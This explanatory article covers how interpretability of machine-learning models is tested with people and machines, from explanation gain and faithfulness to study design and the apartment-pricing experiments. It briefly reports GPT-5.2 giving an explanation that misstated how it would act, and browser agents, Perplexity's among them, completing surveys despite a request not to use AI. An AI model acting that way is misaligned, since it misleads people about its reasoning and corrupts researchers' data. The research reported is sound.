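# Testing whether people and other machines can interpret machine-learning models

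## What does it mean for a model to be interpretable to a person or to another machine?

In machine learning, interpretability is the degree to which a reader can understand a model well enough to do a stated task with it. A machine-learning model is a procedure that turns inputs into an output using numbers that a computer has fitted to past data. Some models are a single line of arithmetic. Others, such as the neural networks behind chatbots, contain billions of fitted numbers, and nobody can trace one of their outputs by hand. Researchers have produced many techniques for making models easier to understand, but they agree much less on how to tell whether a technique has worked.

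For most of the field's history, the reader of a model was a person. Now it may also be an AI agent (a language model that works through a task in many steps, calling tools and reading their results) or an ordinary program that acts on a model's output. Even a very small model is enough to show that these readers need different things.

### One equation and three readers

Suppose that an estate agency prices flats with an equation that it has fitted to past sales:

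price in euros = 3,000 × floor area in square metres + 15,000 × number of bathrooms − 1,000 × age of the building in years

For a 60-square-metre flat with one bathroom in a 20-year-old building, the equation gives 180,000 + 15,000 − 20,000 = 175,000 euros. The agency prints the equation on a sheet and gives the same sheet to a clerk, an AI agent and a listing program.

The clerk has to spot mistakes before a price reaches a seller, and the sheet lets her do this because she can redo the sum. If a colleague types 600 square metres instead of 60, the price jumps to 1,795,000 euros and she can find the term responsible. She can also see that the equation has no term for location, so it gives a flat beside a motorway the same price as an otherwise identical one beside a park, and she can correct for that using her knowledge of the town.

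The AI agent has to report what drives prices. The largest multiplier on the sheet is 15,000, for bathrooms, so an agent that ranks the terms by their multipliers will wrongly name bathrooms as the main driver. If the agency's flats run from 30 to 120 square metres, floor area changes the price by up to 270,000 euros, while going from one bathroom to three adds only 30,000. The agent needs the range of each input, which the sheet does not include. A person with the same task could make the same error, so the task matters as much as the kind of reader.

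The listing program posts the price on a website. It needs the number 175000 in a fixed field and a known currency, and perhaps a warning when a flat is outside the range of past sales, but it has no use for the equation.

Whether this model is interpretable therefore depends on the reader and the task. The sheet is an explanation, which means anything shown to help a reader understand a model, such as an equation, highlighted words, example inputs or a sentence. Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, distinguish the explanation, which is the information a system provides, from the interpretation, which is the understanding a reader gains from it. Interpretation is hard to test mainly because it is inside the reader, where a researcher can't inspect it directly as they can the explanation.

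### Predicting a model and describing it truthfully

Researchers use "simulatability" to mean how well a reader can predict a model's outputs on new inputs after studying the model or its explanation. For example, a clerk who can multiply and add can work out the price of any flat from a three-term equation. A reader can't fully simulate a neural network this way and needs an explanation to predict its outputs.

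A raw score does not show how much the explanation helped, because readers often predict well without one. If a model approves 80 percent of loan applicants, a reader who always answers "approve" will be right 80 percent of the time and will have understood nothing. The remedy is to measure the same reader, or a comparable one, on the same items under both conditions. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, write the result as a simple difference, here called the explanation gain:

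explanation gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

In an experiment by Hase and Bansal (2020), reported in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, trained undergraduates predicted whether a neural network would classify a person, described by a row of data, as earning more than $50,000 a year. Before they saw any explanations, they were right 70.74 percent of the time. Explanations from LIME, which approximates a complex model near one input with a simple weighted sum, raised that by 11.25 points, to about 82 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval was 8.83 points either way, which excluded zero but left the size of the gain uncertain. Four other kinds of explanation produced gains of 0.33 to 5.27 points on the same data, none statistically distinguishable from zero.

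Mayne and colleagues also divide the gain in accuracy by the largest gain possible, which is 1 minus the accuracy without the explanation, because a gain of 11 points means more when only 29 points were available. For LIME, this gives 11.25 / 29.26, or about 38 percent of the possible improvement. A value of 1 means the explanation made prediction perfect, 0 means it made no difference, and a negative value means it made prediction less accurate.

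An explanation can also be convincing but false. Someone might tell the clerk that a flat is expensive because it is in a good neighbourhood, which sounds right, but the equation has no term for neighbourhood. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) uses plausibility for how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness for how accurately it reflects what the model does. It warns that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when explanations have legal consequences.

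Faithfulness is hard to check directly, so Mayne and colleagues test it through prediction. A language model answers a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. Other language models then predict how it will answer a slightly different question, once without the explanation and once with it. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, the explanations raised accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 points. Some explanations were misleading, however. When a car would kill either four men or four women, GPT-5.2 chose to let it continue into the men and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve, although its explanation implied that it would again let the car continue. Between 5 and 15 percent of explanations, depending on the model, led every predictor to the wrong answer. The test makes faithfulness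 measurable but slightly weakens the idea, because an explanation passes if it helps predict answers to similar questions, whether or not it matches the computation inside the model.

### Three levels of evaluation for a human reader

The definition most often used as a starting point comes from *A Roadmap for a Rigorous Science of Interpretability*, in which Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) define interpretability as the ability to explain or present something in terms a human can understand. They objected that researchers either found a system useful in some application and concluded that it must be interpretable, or declared a class of models interpretable and then built better models within it. In their view, both approaches relied on the idea that "you'll know it when you see it", so they proposed three levels of evaluation instead.

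Application-grounded evaluation, the most demanding level, tests a system by having real users do the real task with it. To evaluate a diagnostic aid, researchers would have doctors use it to diagnose patients. For the price sheet, the agency would watch its clerks at work and count the bad prices they missed. Doshi-Velez and Kim add that such a study needs a baseline, which is how much explanations written by people help others do the same task. The evidence is strong because the test directly measures how well the system serves its purpose, but the study is expensive because experts' time is expensive.

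Human-grounded evaluation uses human participants but simplifies the task. Lay people can replace experts such as doctors, which makes larger samples affordable. Participants might choose the better of two explanations, predict a model's output from an input and an explanation (forward simulation), or work out what change to an input would produce a different output (counterfactual simulation).

Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. A researcher computes a proxy for interpretability, such as the number of terms in an equation or the depth of a decision tree (a chart of yes-or-no questions). Proxies are easy to compute and repeat, but they are only as good as the evidence linking them to human understanding. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend them mainly for kinds of model that experiments have already shown people can understand, for methods still at an early stage, and for cases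 where experiments on people would be unethical.

The levels depend on one another. Counting an equation's terms is a useful test if people predict the outputs of short equations better than those of long ones, and predicting outputs is a useful test if people who do it well also catch more bad prices. Doshi-Velez and Kim listed these links as open problems in 2017. *Position* (2026), a paper on the state of explainability research, still treats them as open and proposes that researchers explicitly validate automated scores against people's performance on a particular task.

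### Readers that are not people

Only the wording of this scheme requires the reader to be human, and a formal definition from the same year dropped the requirement. *TIP* (2017) measures interpretability relative to a "target model", which may or may not be a person. Let the reader's expected error on a task be *e* before help and *e′* afterwards. The help is δ-interpretable to that reader if *e′* ≤ δ × *e*. If a clerk misprices 20 flats in a hundred without the sheet and 15 with it, the sheet satisfies the condition with δ = 0.75. The same calculation works for a semiconductor engineer, one of the paper's own cases, and for software. It measures the reader's own performance on a task, which doesn't show whether the reader can predict the model.

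Tomsett and colleagues sort readers into six roles around a machine-learning system: creators build it, operators feed it inputs and receive its outputs, executors make decisions based on those outputs, decision-subjects are affected by the decisions, data-subjects supplied the training data, and examiners audit the system. One reader can hold several roles. Someone planning a route on a phone, for example, is operator, executor and decision-subject. Tomsett and colleagues expected people to fill most of the roles in 2018 and thought that machines might increasingly take them over. In one of their examples, advertisers' models bid for space on a web page, and the website itself is already both operator and executor.

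The roles matter for testing because people in them have different goals, which can conflict. A loan applicant wants to know what to change to get a better score, while the lender may worry that an applicant who understands the model too well will game it. Well-meaning readers can also have different needs. In *Interpretability requirements*, a University of York guidance page for safety-critical systems, Ward notes that developers mostly need to understand a model's overall logic, while end users need reasons for individual decisions.

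The broadest recent definition comes from Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*. They define interpretability relative to a "target entity", which may be an expert, a group of people, an idealised user or another AI. They then work out the case of a reader with a fixed vocabulary, a way of giving each word in it a value, and limited time or computing power. For such a reader they lay down three conditions:

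- The model and the reader must mean the same thing by each concept. If the price equation counts balconies as floor area and the clerk does not, she will misread it.
- The concepts must determine the output. If two flats agree on area, bathrooms and age, the price must be the same, whatever else differs.
- The model must combine the concepts in ways that the reader can work through. A rule with a thousand conditions may be perfectly well defined, yet no person can process it.

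The last condition shows why the answer can change with the reader, since a program may easily run through a thousand conditions. Barbiero and colleagues present the conditions as premises and compare them to Euclid's postulates, which can be changed to produce a different, equally consistent theory. The theory alone therefore cannot establish whether a particular clerk or agent understands a particular model, so the reader still has to be tested. The question has become more pressing since researchers began to build models for AI agents to read, as in *Agentic-imodels* (2026).

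### Validation without an answer key

Engineers distinguish verification, which checks that a system meets its specification, from validation, which checks that it serves its user's purpose. A tester can verify the agency's pricing program by entering 60, 1 and 20 and confirming that it returns 175,000, and by checking that the printed equation has three terms and matches the one in the software. These checks don't show whether the clerk catches bad prices with the sheet in front of her. Testing that requires giving her some bad prices without telling her and counting how many she catches.

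Interpretability falls under validation because of why people want it. Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that people need explanations when they have not completely formalised a problem. Machines sort post by postcode without providing explanations, because mistakes have minor consequences or because long use has shown that the system works. But nobody can list every situation in which a self-driving car might fail. A lender may want a fair model without being able to write down every form of unfairness. A clinical system may be designed to lower cholesterol without accounting for whether patients will keep to the treatment. A complete specification would make ordinary tests sufficient in these last three cases, but none exists.

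Understanding also has no reference answers to test it against. Someone testing a spam filter can compare its output with messages that people have labelled, but most models have no comparable list of correct explanations, let alone of correct states of mind. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) compares this to judging how well an algorithm has grouped data when nobody knows the true groups. It constructs artificial images, tables and time series for which the correct explanation is known in advance. This makes it possible to check explanations in those artificial cases, but not whether a reader has understood them, since a reader can misunderstand even a perfect explanation.

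Asking readers whether they understand a model is not a reliable test of whether they do. Hase and Bansal had participants rate explanations and found no sign that the ratings predicted which explanations helped. Researchers instead have to infer understanding from what readers can do after seeing an explanation, such as predict an output, catch an error or make a repair.

That inference can go wrong too. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a translation model that must choose a grammatical gender when it renders "the doctor" in Spanish. If every doctor in the training data is a man and every man is a doctor, a unit inside the model that responds to these sentences could stand for "doctor" or for "male". Both readings predict the model's behaviour equally well on sentences like those in the data, but only the "doctor" reading implies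 that the model infers gender from profession. To tell them apart, a tester must include sentences that break the pattern, such as one about a man who is not a doctor. A reader's score therefore depends on which items the tester chose, so the test needs checking as much as the reader does. In figures that *Position* reports, 44.1 percent of the practitioners who responded named not knowing how to check the quality of explanations as a main obstacle.

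### The legal requirement

The EU's AI Act will soon require "high-risk" systems to be interpretable. According to the current text on the European Commission's *Article 13* page, they must be transparent enough for deployers, the organisations or people who use them, to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". Under *Article 14*, also on the Commission's site, the people overseeing a system must be able to interpret its output correctly, notice anomalies, stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on it, and override or stop it. For certain biometric identification systems, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions in areas such as law enforcement. Article 14 refers to "natural persons" throughout, so an AI agent that reads the output cannot fulfil the duty on its own.

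Neither article applies yet. Under an amending regulation published on EUR-Lex, both will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including recruitment, credit scoring and education, and from 2 August 2028 to products that fall under Annex I, such as medical devices and lifts. These dates are fixed and do not depend on the publication of technical standards, whose lateness was one reason for the postponement (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). Neither article sets a test or a pass mark for correct interpretation.

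## How do you test whether a person understands a model?

The law leaves the design of such a test to whoever runs it. Suppose the estate agency wants to know whether its clerk understands the price equation. It has to set her a task, find someone to compare her with and decide what to record. A careless choice in any of these can let someone who has understood nothing score well.

### The tasks

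In forward simulation, a participant predicts the model's output for new inputs. The clerk would work out that an 80-square-metre flat with two bathrooms in a ten-year-old building comes to 240,000 + 30,000 − 10,000 = 260,000 euros. In Hase and Bansal's version, participants studied 16 examples that showed the model's predictions but no explanations, then predicted its output for 16 or 32 new inputs. Next, they studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the output for the same new inputs again. They could not look at the examples while predicting, and some said they struggled to remember what they had learned. A low score may therefore reflect the limits of memory as well as a poor explanation.

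Counterfactual simulation tests whether a participant knows how changing a model's input changes its output. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) proposed asking people which change would produce a desired output. Hase and Bansal instead changed the input themselves and asked people to predict the output, which is easier to do with many participants. For example, if the clerk's 175,000-euro flat gains a second bathroom, she should predict that the model will output 190,000 euros.

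One of their items shows how an explanation can be accurate and still fail this test. The model judged a review of a "bittersweet" film positive, but judged it negative when "bittersweet" was replaced with "teary" and two other words were changed. Anchor, a method that looks for a rule sufficient to produce a prediction, gave the presence of "bittersweet" as its rule. That rule covers only reviews containing the word, so it didn't help with the altered one. After seeing explanations from Anchor or one of the other methods, participants got 7 of 13 answers right.

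A third task is to find the model's errors. The agency could slip some bad prices into the clerk's list and count how many she catches. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) showed participants 24 photographs of meals and asked whether fat made up more than a stated share of the nutrients. A simulated AI recommended an answer each time and was wrong on six. Accuracy on those six shows whether people notice the AI's mistakes. A prediction task can miss this, because someone may correctly predict that an AI will call a dish fatty without realising that the dish is lean.

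Researchers can also ask participants to choose between options. Asking which of two explanations is better mostly measures preference, because neither answer is wrong. *Conversational Explanations* (2025) instead had participants use explanations to choose between models, where one choice was better than the other. The intruder test, in which participants pick the item that does not belong with the others, also has a right answer. Doshi-Velez and Kim count it as a form of forward simulation.

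The choice of task can change the conclusion. Buçinca and colleagues used the same meals for a prediction task and a decision task. Some explanations showed four similar meals and others listed the ingredients that the AI had recognised. People predicted the AI's answer correctly 64 percent of the time with either kind of explanation. When other participants had to judge the fat content themselves and the AI was wrong, they were right 63 percent of the time with the similar meals and 48 percent with the ingredients. The researchers suggest that predicting the AI's answer forces people to study its explanation, whereas people making a decision can ignore it. They repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

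### The comparison groups

Measuring the explanation gain requires a score from people who did not see the explanation. When the model also gives advice, the test needs two such groups, one with the advice and one without. In the decision task, Buçinca and colleagues gave 18 people no AI, 19 people the AI's recommendations, and 65 people recommendations with explanations. The groups were right 46, 68 and 74 percent of the time, respectively. Without the second group, a researcher would have credited the explanations with the full 28-point rise, although 22 points came from the advice alone.

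A researcher can compare different people or test the same people twice. Testing the same people twice controls for differences in ability and needs fewer participants, but they may improve simply through practice. Buçinca and colleagues combined the two designs. They randomly assigned people to the three groups, and everyone who saw explanations saw both kinds, with the order reversed for half of them.

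### What to record

Accuracy is the main measure, and it is worth reporting separately for cases where the model was right and cases where it was wrong, since an overall average can hide how often people accept the model's mistakes. Response time also matters, because a doctor at a bedside may not have time to use an explanation that takes long to read. Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Explainability*, a framework from the US Food and Drug Administration, cite an experiment in which people took 140 percent longer with explanations drawn as graphs than with ordinary heatmaps. After the designers added interactive arrows, response times fell by 30 percent and accuracy rose by 30 percent.

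Schmidt and Biessmann (2019), in *Quantifying Interpretability and Trust in Machine Learning Systems*, combine accuracy and time in one number:

information transfer rate = mutual information between the person's answers and the model's outputs ÷ average seconds per answer

Mutual information measures, in bits, how much one set of answers reveals about another. In a yes-or-no task where both outputs are equally common and errors fall evenly on each, a person who matches the model 90 percent of the time conveys 0.53 bits per answer, and one who matches it 80 percent of the time conveys 0.28. If the first takes ten seconds per answer and the second takes five, their rates are 0.053 and 0.056 bits per second, so the faster, less accurate person scores higher. That may suit sorting film reviews, but it would be a poor way to rank radiologists, so a study should also report accuracy and time separately.

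The same paper measures reliance by dividing the rate at which people's answers match the model's by the rate at which they match the correct answers. A ratio above 1 means people tend to follow the model even when it is wrong. Schmidt and Biessmann say the ratio also reflects how long people think, but time cancels out if both rates use the same average time. Researchers have to compare people's times on the model's right and wrong outputs to learn whether they slow down when it errs.

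Measuring people's confidence is useful mainly when you also measure their accuracy, because a clerk who is sure of a wrong price will not check it. Buçinca and colleagues cite work by Green and Chen in which people who were more confident in their performance did worse.

### Asking people whether they understood

Asking people whether they understand a model is much easier than testing whether they do. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), 128 participants rated their understanding of charts that explain a model's behaviour, with and without an AI-written explanation. The written explanation raised the ratings by an estimated 0.35, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.27 to 0.43. This is good evidence that people felt they understood more, but the ratings don't measure whether they did.

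Psychologists have long known that people can feel they understand something when they don't. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes Rozenblit and Keil's work on the "illusion of explanatory depth", in which people think they know how a bicycle or a zip works until they have to explain it in detail. It also describes a study by Chromik and colleagues in which people felt they understood an AI system after reading its explanations but then predicted its decisions poorly.

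In the meal experiment's decision task, 63 percent of participants preferred the AI that listed ingredients, and they trusted it more, but they caught more of the AI's errors when it showed similar meals. They rated their understanding about equally with both explanations. Hase and Bansal found no link between ratings and performance in 1,155 answers. On film reviews, an explanation rated 5 out of 7 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. A modest link is still possible, but ratings can't replace a test.

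Ratings help predict whether people will want to use an explanation. They belong in a study as a separate result. *Explanation Navigator* (2026), for example, recorded both how accurately 316 participants read an explanation and how easy they found it.

### How a good score can mislead

An explanation leaks when it gives away the answer. LIME, for example, shows the model's predicted probability along with its weights, so a participant who sees a LIME explanation of the test input can read off the answer. Hase and Bansal found three earlier studies that had used the same inputs for explanation and for testing. In their own forward simulation experiments, they never tested participants on the explained examples, and in their counterfactual simulation experiments, they explained the original input and asked about the altered one.

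Explanations in ordinary sentences are harder to treat this way, because they usually concern one particular answer. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) count an explanation as leaking if a reader can name the model's output from the explanation alone, without the input. They estimate that human-written explanations for two language datasets leak about 85 and 97 percent of the time. Because leaking does not make an explanation bad, they keep such items, calculate the explanation gain separately for leaking and non-leaking items, and average the two results with equal weight.

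Suppose that 80 of 100 explanations leak. On those items, accuracy rises 45 points, from 50 to 95 percent, and on the other 20 it falls 5 points, from 50 to 45 percent. The ordinary gain is 0.8 × 45 − 0.2 × 5 = 35 points, while the adjusted gain is (45 − 5) / 2 = 20 points. If 97 percent of explanations leak, half of the adjusted gain depends on the other 3 percent of items, so it will be noisy unless the test is very large. Hase and colleagues used a language model as the main reader, but the calculation also works with people if some of them see only the explanations.

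People can also predict a model's output from prior knowledge without understanding the model. The network that Hase and Bansal used to classify incomes was right 83 percent of the time, so on a random sample, a participant who knew nothing about the network but always gave the true answer would match it 83 percent of the time. The researchers therefore chose equal numbers of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives, which cut the score for that strategy to 50 percent. In their prediction task, Buçinca and colleagues printed the true fat content next to each meal so that knowing about food gave nobody an advantage. It also helps to record how familiar participants are with the subject. In *Explanation Navigator*, which used credit applications, 26 participants reported no knowledge of the subject and 61 reported moderate or extensive knowledge. That spread could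 distort a comparison if one group happened to get more of the knowledgeable participants.

People also learn during a test. Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement between their two rounds to the explanations, but participants also saw the 16 examples twice and answered the same questions twice. The study had no group that repeated the procedure without explanations, which would have measured the effect of practice. Practice probably had little effect, since it should have raised the scores for all five methods, and several barely changed. A group without explanations matters more when participants get feedback. In *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026), participants saw the true value, the AI's prediction and the explanation after each answer, and people can learn from the first two alone. Only one of the study's two kinds of explanation improved understanding significantly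 compared with a control group.

### Participants who are not the intended readers

Undergraduates and online workers are easy to recruit, but a test on them is weak evidence of how a pilot or a radiologist would read the same explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest giving real experts a shorter or partial version of their task, which makes more of them willing to take part. If even that is impractical, researchers should at least state who the explanation is for and who tested it. Lago and colleagues propose a standard card for medical devices that states the audience, the task and how the developer validated the explanation.

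A newer problem is that online participants may not do the work themselves. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a survey about drones and privacy in July and August 2025 and logged copying, pasting and typing. They flagged people who had copied text from the survey and pasted text from elsewhere, who had pasted something for every open question, or who admitted using AI. This flagged 8 percent of participants in the basic version of the survey on the recruitment platform Prolific, and 83.7 percent on Amazon Mechanical Turk. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* reports that across three Prolific studies with 928 participants between May and July 2025, about 9 percent submitted answers consistent with help from AI or another person, despite measures to deter it.

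Chatbot answers can raise or lower scores. In the three Prolific studies, the suspected cheats outscored everyone else by up to 1.5 standard deviations. In Xu and Malkin's survey, 67.4 percent of suspected cheats answered a reading-comprehension question correctly, against 90.9 percent of the rest, possibly because they used AI for the written answers and clicked through the multiple-choice questions carelessly. In a test of understanding, high chatbot scores are the more insidious problem, because they occur both in the group with the explanation and in the group without it, which hides part of the gain from the explanation.

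It is less clear how many participants hand the whole task to an AI agent, which *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) distinguishes from getting partial help with wording or translation. A study covered in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) found that fewer than 1 percent of about 4,800 responses from 12 survey companies contained text that a human had probably not written, compared with about 16 percent of 400 responses from Mechanical Turk. Prolific funded the study and built the detector, which outside researchers cannot check. The figure of under 1 percent is compatible with Xu and Malkin's 8 percent, since a person who pastes in a few answers from a chatbot is not an agent.

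Agents can complete such surveys. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin told three commercial browser agents to fill in their survey. Perplexity's agent finished all ten times, Anthropic's Claude five times, and Google's Gemini never. When the survey opened with a request not to use AI, Claude's agent refused in all 30 attempts, across three different prompts, but Perplexity's still finished seven times out of 30. These products change quickly, and a participant could write a more evasive prompt.

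Xu and Malkin recommend asking people not to use AI, asking afterwards whether they did, and logging keystrokes and pasting. Disabling paste worked badly on Mechanical Turk, where 29.4 percent of the responses were then useless, such as "yes" in reply to an open question. Xu and Malkin also recommend open questions that people and chatbots tend to answer differently. When asked whom they would most like to have dinner with, 16 of 46 suspected AI users named a scientist, compared with only one of the other participants. A prediction test needs at least one such question, because a participant who clicks on an answer suggested by a chatbot leaves no pasted text. For a small study, the most reliable protection is to supervise people in person, as Hase and Bansal did.

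### How many people a test needs

Suppose that people predict a model correctly 60 percent of the time without an explanation, and a researcher wants to detect a rise to 70 percent. By convention, she accepts a 5 percent chance of reporting a difference when none exists, and wants an 80 percent chance (the test's "power") of detecting the rise if it is real. In the standard formula for two separate groups, these choices enter as 1.96 and 0.842. If each person gives one answer:

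people per group = (1.96 + 0.842)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.3) / (0.7 − 0.6)² = 7.85 × 0.45 / 0.01 ≈ 353

The products 0.6 × 0.4 and 0.7 × 0.3 are the variances of a single right-or-wrong answer in each group. The formula divides by the square of the difference, so detecting a small gain takes many people. Detecting a rise from 60 to 65 percent would take about 1,470 people per group.

Asking each person ten questions reduces the number, though not to a tenth, because someone who gets one answer right is more likely to get the others right. If the correlation between two answers from the same person is 0.1, the researcher multiplies the required number of answers by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.9:

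people per group = 353 × 1.9 / 10 ≈ 67

Adding more questions per person soon stops helping. With 100 questions each, the study would still need about 38 people per group, and no number of questions could bring that below 353 × 0.1, or about 35. The correlation of 0.1 is a guess until someone has run a pilot, and the number of people needed depends heavily on it. At 0.3, ten questions each would require 131 people per group. The calculation also treats the questions as interchangeable. If everyone answers the same ten, the result may hold only for those ten, which is why Hase and Bansal accounted for variation between questions as well as between people in their confidence intervals.

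Participants' use of AI further raises the number of people needed. If 9 percent of each group leave the answers to a chatbot that does equally well with or without the explanation, a true gain of 10 points shrinks to about 9. Detecting a rise from 60 to 69 percent takes about 440 people per group with one answer each, or 84 with ten, roughly a quarter more than without AI use. This is in line with the simulations in *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*, which found that undetected cheating at this level could raise the required sample by up to 30 percent.

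### How often researchers run such tests

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, worked with a librarian to search a large research database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 mentioned testing with people in the title or abstract, and 16 of those turned out to be off topic. The researchers read the remaining 237 and found that 128 had tested their method with people in some form. That is 54 percent of the papers they read and 0.7 percent of all the papers they found.

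The 0.7 percent figure is probably too low. The search terms included "user test" and "human evaluation" but not "user study", a common name for this kind of experiment, and the search would also have missed papers that mentioned their participants only in the main text. Suh and colleagues point out that even if the true share were ten times higher, it would be only 7 percent. They also cite an earlier review of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, in which one in five tested its method with users. Even by that figure, most methods are published without such a test.

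Money does not fully explain this. Buçinca and colleagues paid online participants $5 for a session of about ten minutes and 24 decisions. At that rate, two groups of 67 would cost $670 before the platform's fees. Recruiting 134 radiologists would be harder, and some of the papers Suh and colleagues read tested their methods on only two or three experts.

Many of the 128 tests were also weak. Thirteen papers did not report how many people took part, and many did not describe the participants' expertise or their relationship to the researchers. Some compared the new method with an obviously worse explanation that contained logical flaws or grammatical errors. Others only asked participants a yes-or-no question about whether they thought the method was explainable.

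## Why do people misjudge models that were built to be readable?

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked people to estimate the selling prices of New York apartments using a pricing model, and varied how much of the model they could see. The project grew to four experiments with 3,800 participants. The researchers preregistered their hypotheses, recording them before collecting the data so that they could not choose a favourable comparison afterwards. They expected people who could see a model's workings to be better at spotting its mistakes. In two of the first three experiments those people were worse at it, and in the other there was no difference.

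### The apartment experiments

For the first experiment, the researchers recruited 1,250 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk and paid each $2.50. They randomly assigned them to one of five groups. One group had no model. The other four had a model that used either two inputs or eight, and either saw its multipliers or saw only its predictions. The two-input model was a line of arithmetic:

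price in dollars = 350,000 × number of bathrooms + 1,000 × floor area in square feet − 260,000

The eight-input model kept these three numbers and added terms for inputs such as the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. With one exception, the researchers chose apartments for which both models gave the same price to the nearest $100,000. Everyone saw all eight facts about each apartment. Differences between the groups with a model therefore came from how the researchers presented the model.

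Participants practised on ten apartments and learned the real price of each. Then, for each of twelve new apartments, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the selling price. The table shows the average results for the ten ordinary apartments among the twelve, from the version published in 2021.

| Model | Error in guessing the model's prediction | Distance of own estimate from the model's | Error in estimating the real price |
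|---|---|---|---|
| Two inputs, workings shown | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Eight inputs, workings shown | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Two inputs, workings hidden | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Eight inputs, workings hidden | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
| No model | – | – | $331,000 |

People who saw the workings of the two-input model predicted its output best, as the researchers had expected. Seeing the workings of the eight-input model did not help, and the people who saw them predicted their model's output worst.

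Predicting a model well did not make people follow it. On average, final estimates were $155,000 from the model's predictions in the group with the short, open model and $151,000 in the group with the long, hidden one, a difference well within chance. People would have done better by following the model, whose average error on these ten apartments was about $178,000, lower than that of any group. People who saw the workings strayed slightly further from the model than people who did not. The group with the short, open model said they were a little more confident in it than others were in the long, hidden one, but this did not show in their estimates, and the difference in confidence did not reappear in the second experiment.

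The last two apartments were included to test whether people would correct a large mistake by the model. One was invented by the researchers and had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The short model priced it at 1,050,000 + 726,000 − 260,000 = $1,516,000, shown as $1.5 million, because it added $350,000 for every bathroom, no matter how few people could live there. Average estimates in the four groups with a model ranged from $1.25 million to $1.48 million, and people who could see how the model calculated its price stayed closer to that inflated figure than those who couldn't. Calculated from the published test statistics, the difference is about 0.19 standard deviations, which is small but unlikely to be chance (p = 0.003).

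The other apartment was real and had one bedroom and two bathrooms. It sold for $649,000, and the short model priced it at $1.19 million. People with a model made larger errors than people without one, and among those with a model, people who saw its workings made larger errors than people who did not. The evidence is less clear than for the invented apartment, because the four groups did not differ significantly in how far they moved away from the model's price.

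Most Americans are unfamiliar with Manhattan prices, so the second experiment repeated the first with 750 new people and prices a tenth as high. People again found the short, open model the easiest to predict but followed it no more closely than the other models. Those who saw a model's workings again corrected the three-bathroom mistake less, this time by about 0.34 standard deviations.

In the third experiment the harm disappeared. A thousand new participants first estimated the price of all twelve apartments without any model. Only then did they see the model and revise their estimates. This let the researchers calculate a standard measure from studies of advice:

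weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |model's prediction − first estimate|

If the estate agency's clerk first values a flat at 150,000 euros, sees the model's 175,000 and settles on 165,000, she has moved 15,000 of the 25,000 euros toward the model's price, so her weight of advice is 0.6. A value of 1 would mean that she adopted the model's price. People gave statistically indistinguishable weights to the short model with visible workings and the long one with hidden workings. Telling one group that the predictions came from a "human expert" made no difference either. On both odd apartments, people who saw the workings corrected the model about as well as everyone else this time.

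### Information overload, and how the researchers tested it

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that information overload is one reason the order of the steps mattered. The numbers on the screen may have drawn attention away from the apartment itself, so people did not notice its three bathrooms. People who first priced the apartment unaided had looked at it properly before they saw any model.

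The other is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. In the first two experiments, people could see their own guess of the model's prediction when they made their final estimate. Those who understood the model accurately guessed its inflated price, so they may have anchored on it. People who weren't shown how the model worked wrongly assumed it would account for the odd layout, so they guessed lower.

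The fourth experiment, with 800 new participants, separated the two. It used only the two-input model and removed that anchor by no longer asking anyone to guess the model's predictions. Half the participants also saw a warning above each odd apartment that its combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual.

Without the warning, people who saw the workings valued the three-bathroom apartment at an average of $1.43 million, compared with $1.32 million for people who did not. Anchoring on a guess could not explain this gap, because nobody had made one. With the warning, both averages fell to $1.27 million. For an even stranger apartment, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet, the averages were $1.03 million and $0.92 million without the warning. With it, they were $0.89 million and $0.84 million, and the difference was no longer significant.

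A one-line warning removed the harm, which is useful for designing such screens but is weaker evidence that overload was the cause. A warning draws attention to the bathrooms, so it would probably close the gap whatever had made people miss them. The short model's workings are three fixed numbers and a sum, which isn't much to be overwhelmed by. If numbers on the screen were the problem, eight inputs should also have been clearly worse than two, but the researchers saw no strong effect of the number of inputs on how well people corrected mistakes. Another possibility is that seeing a sum add up makes its answer look justified. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues acknowledge that they recorded nothing about how people reasoned, such as spoken thoughts, which might have shown the cause.

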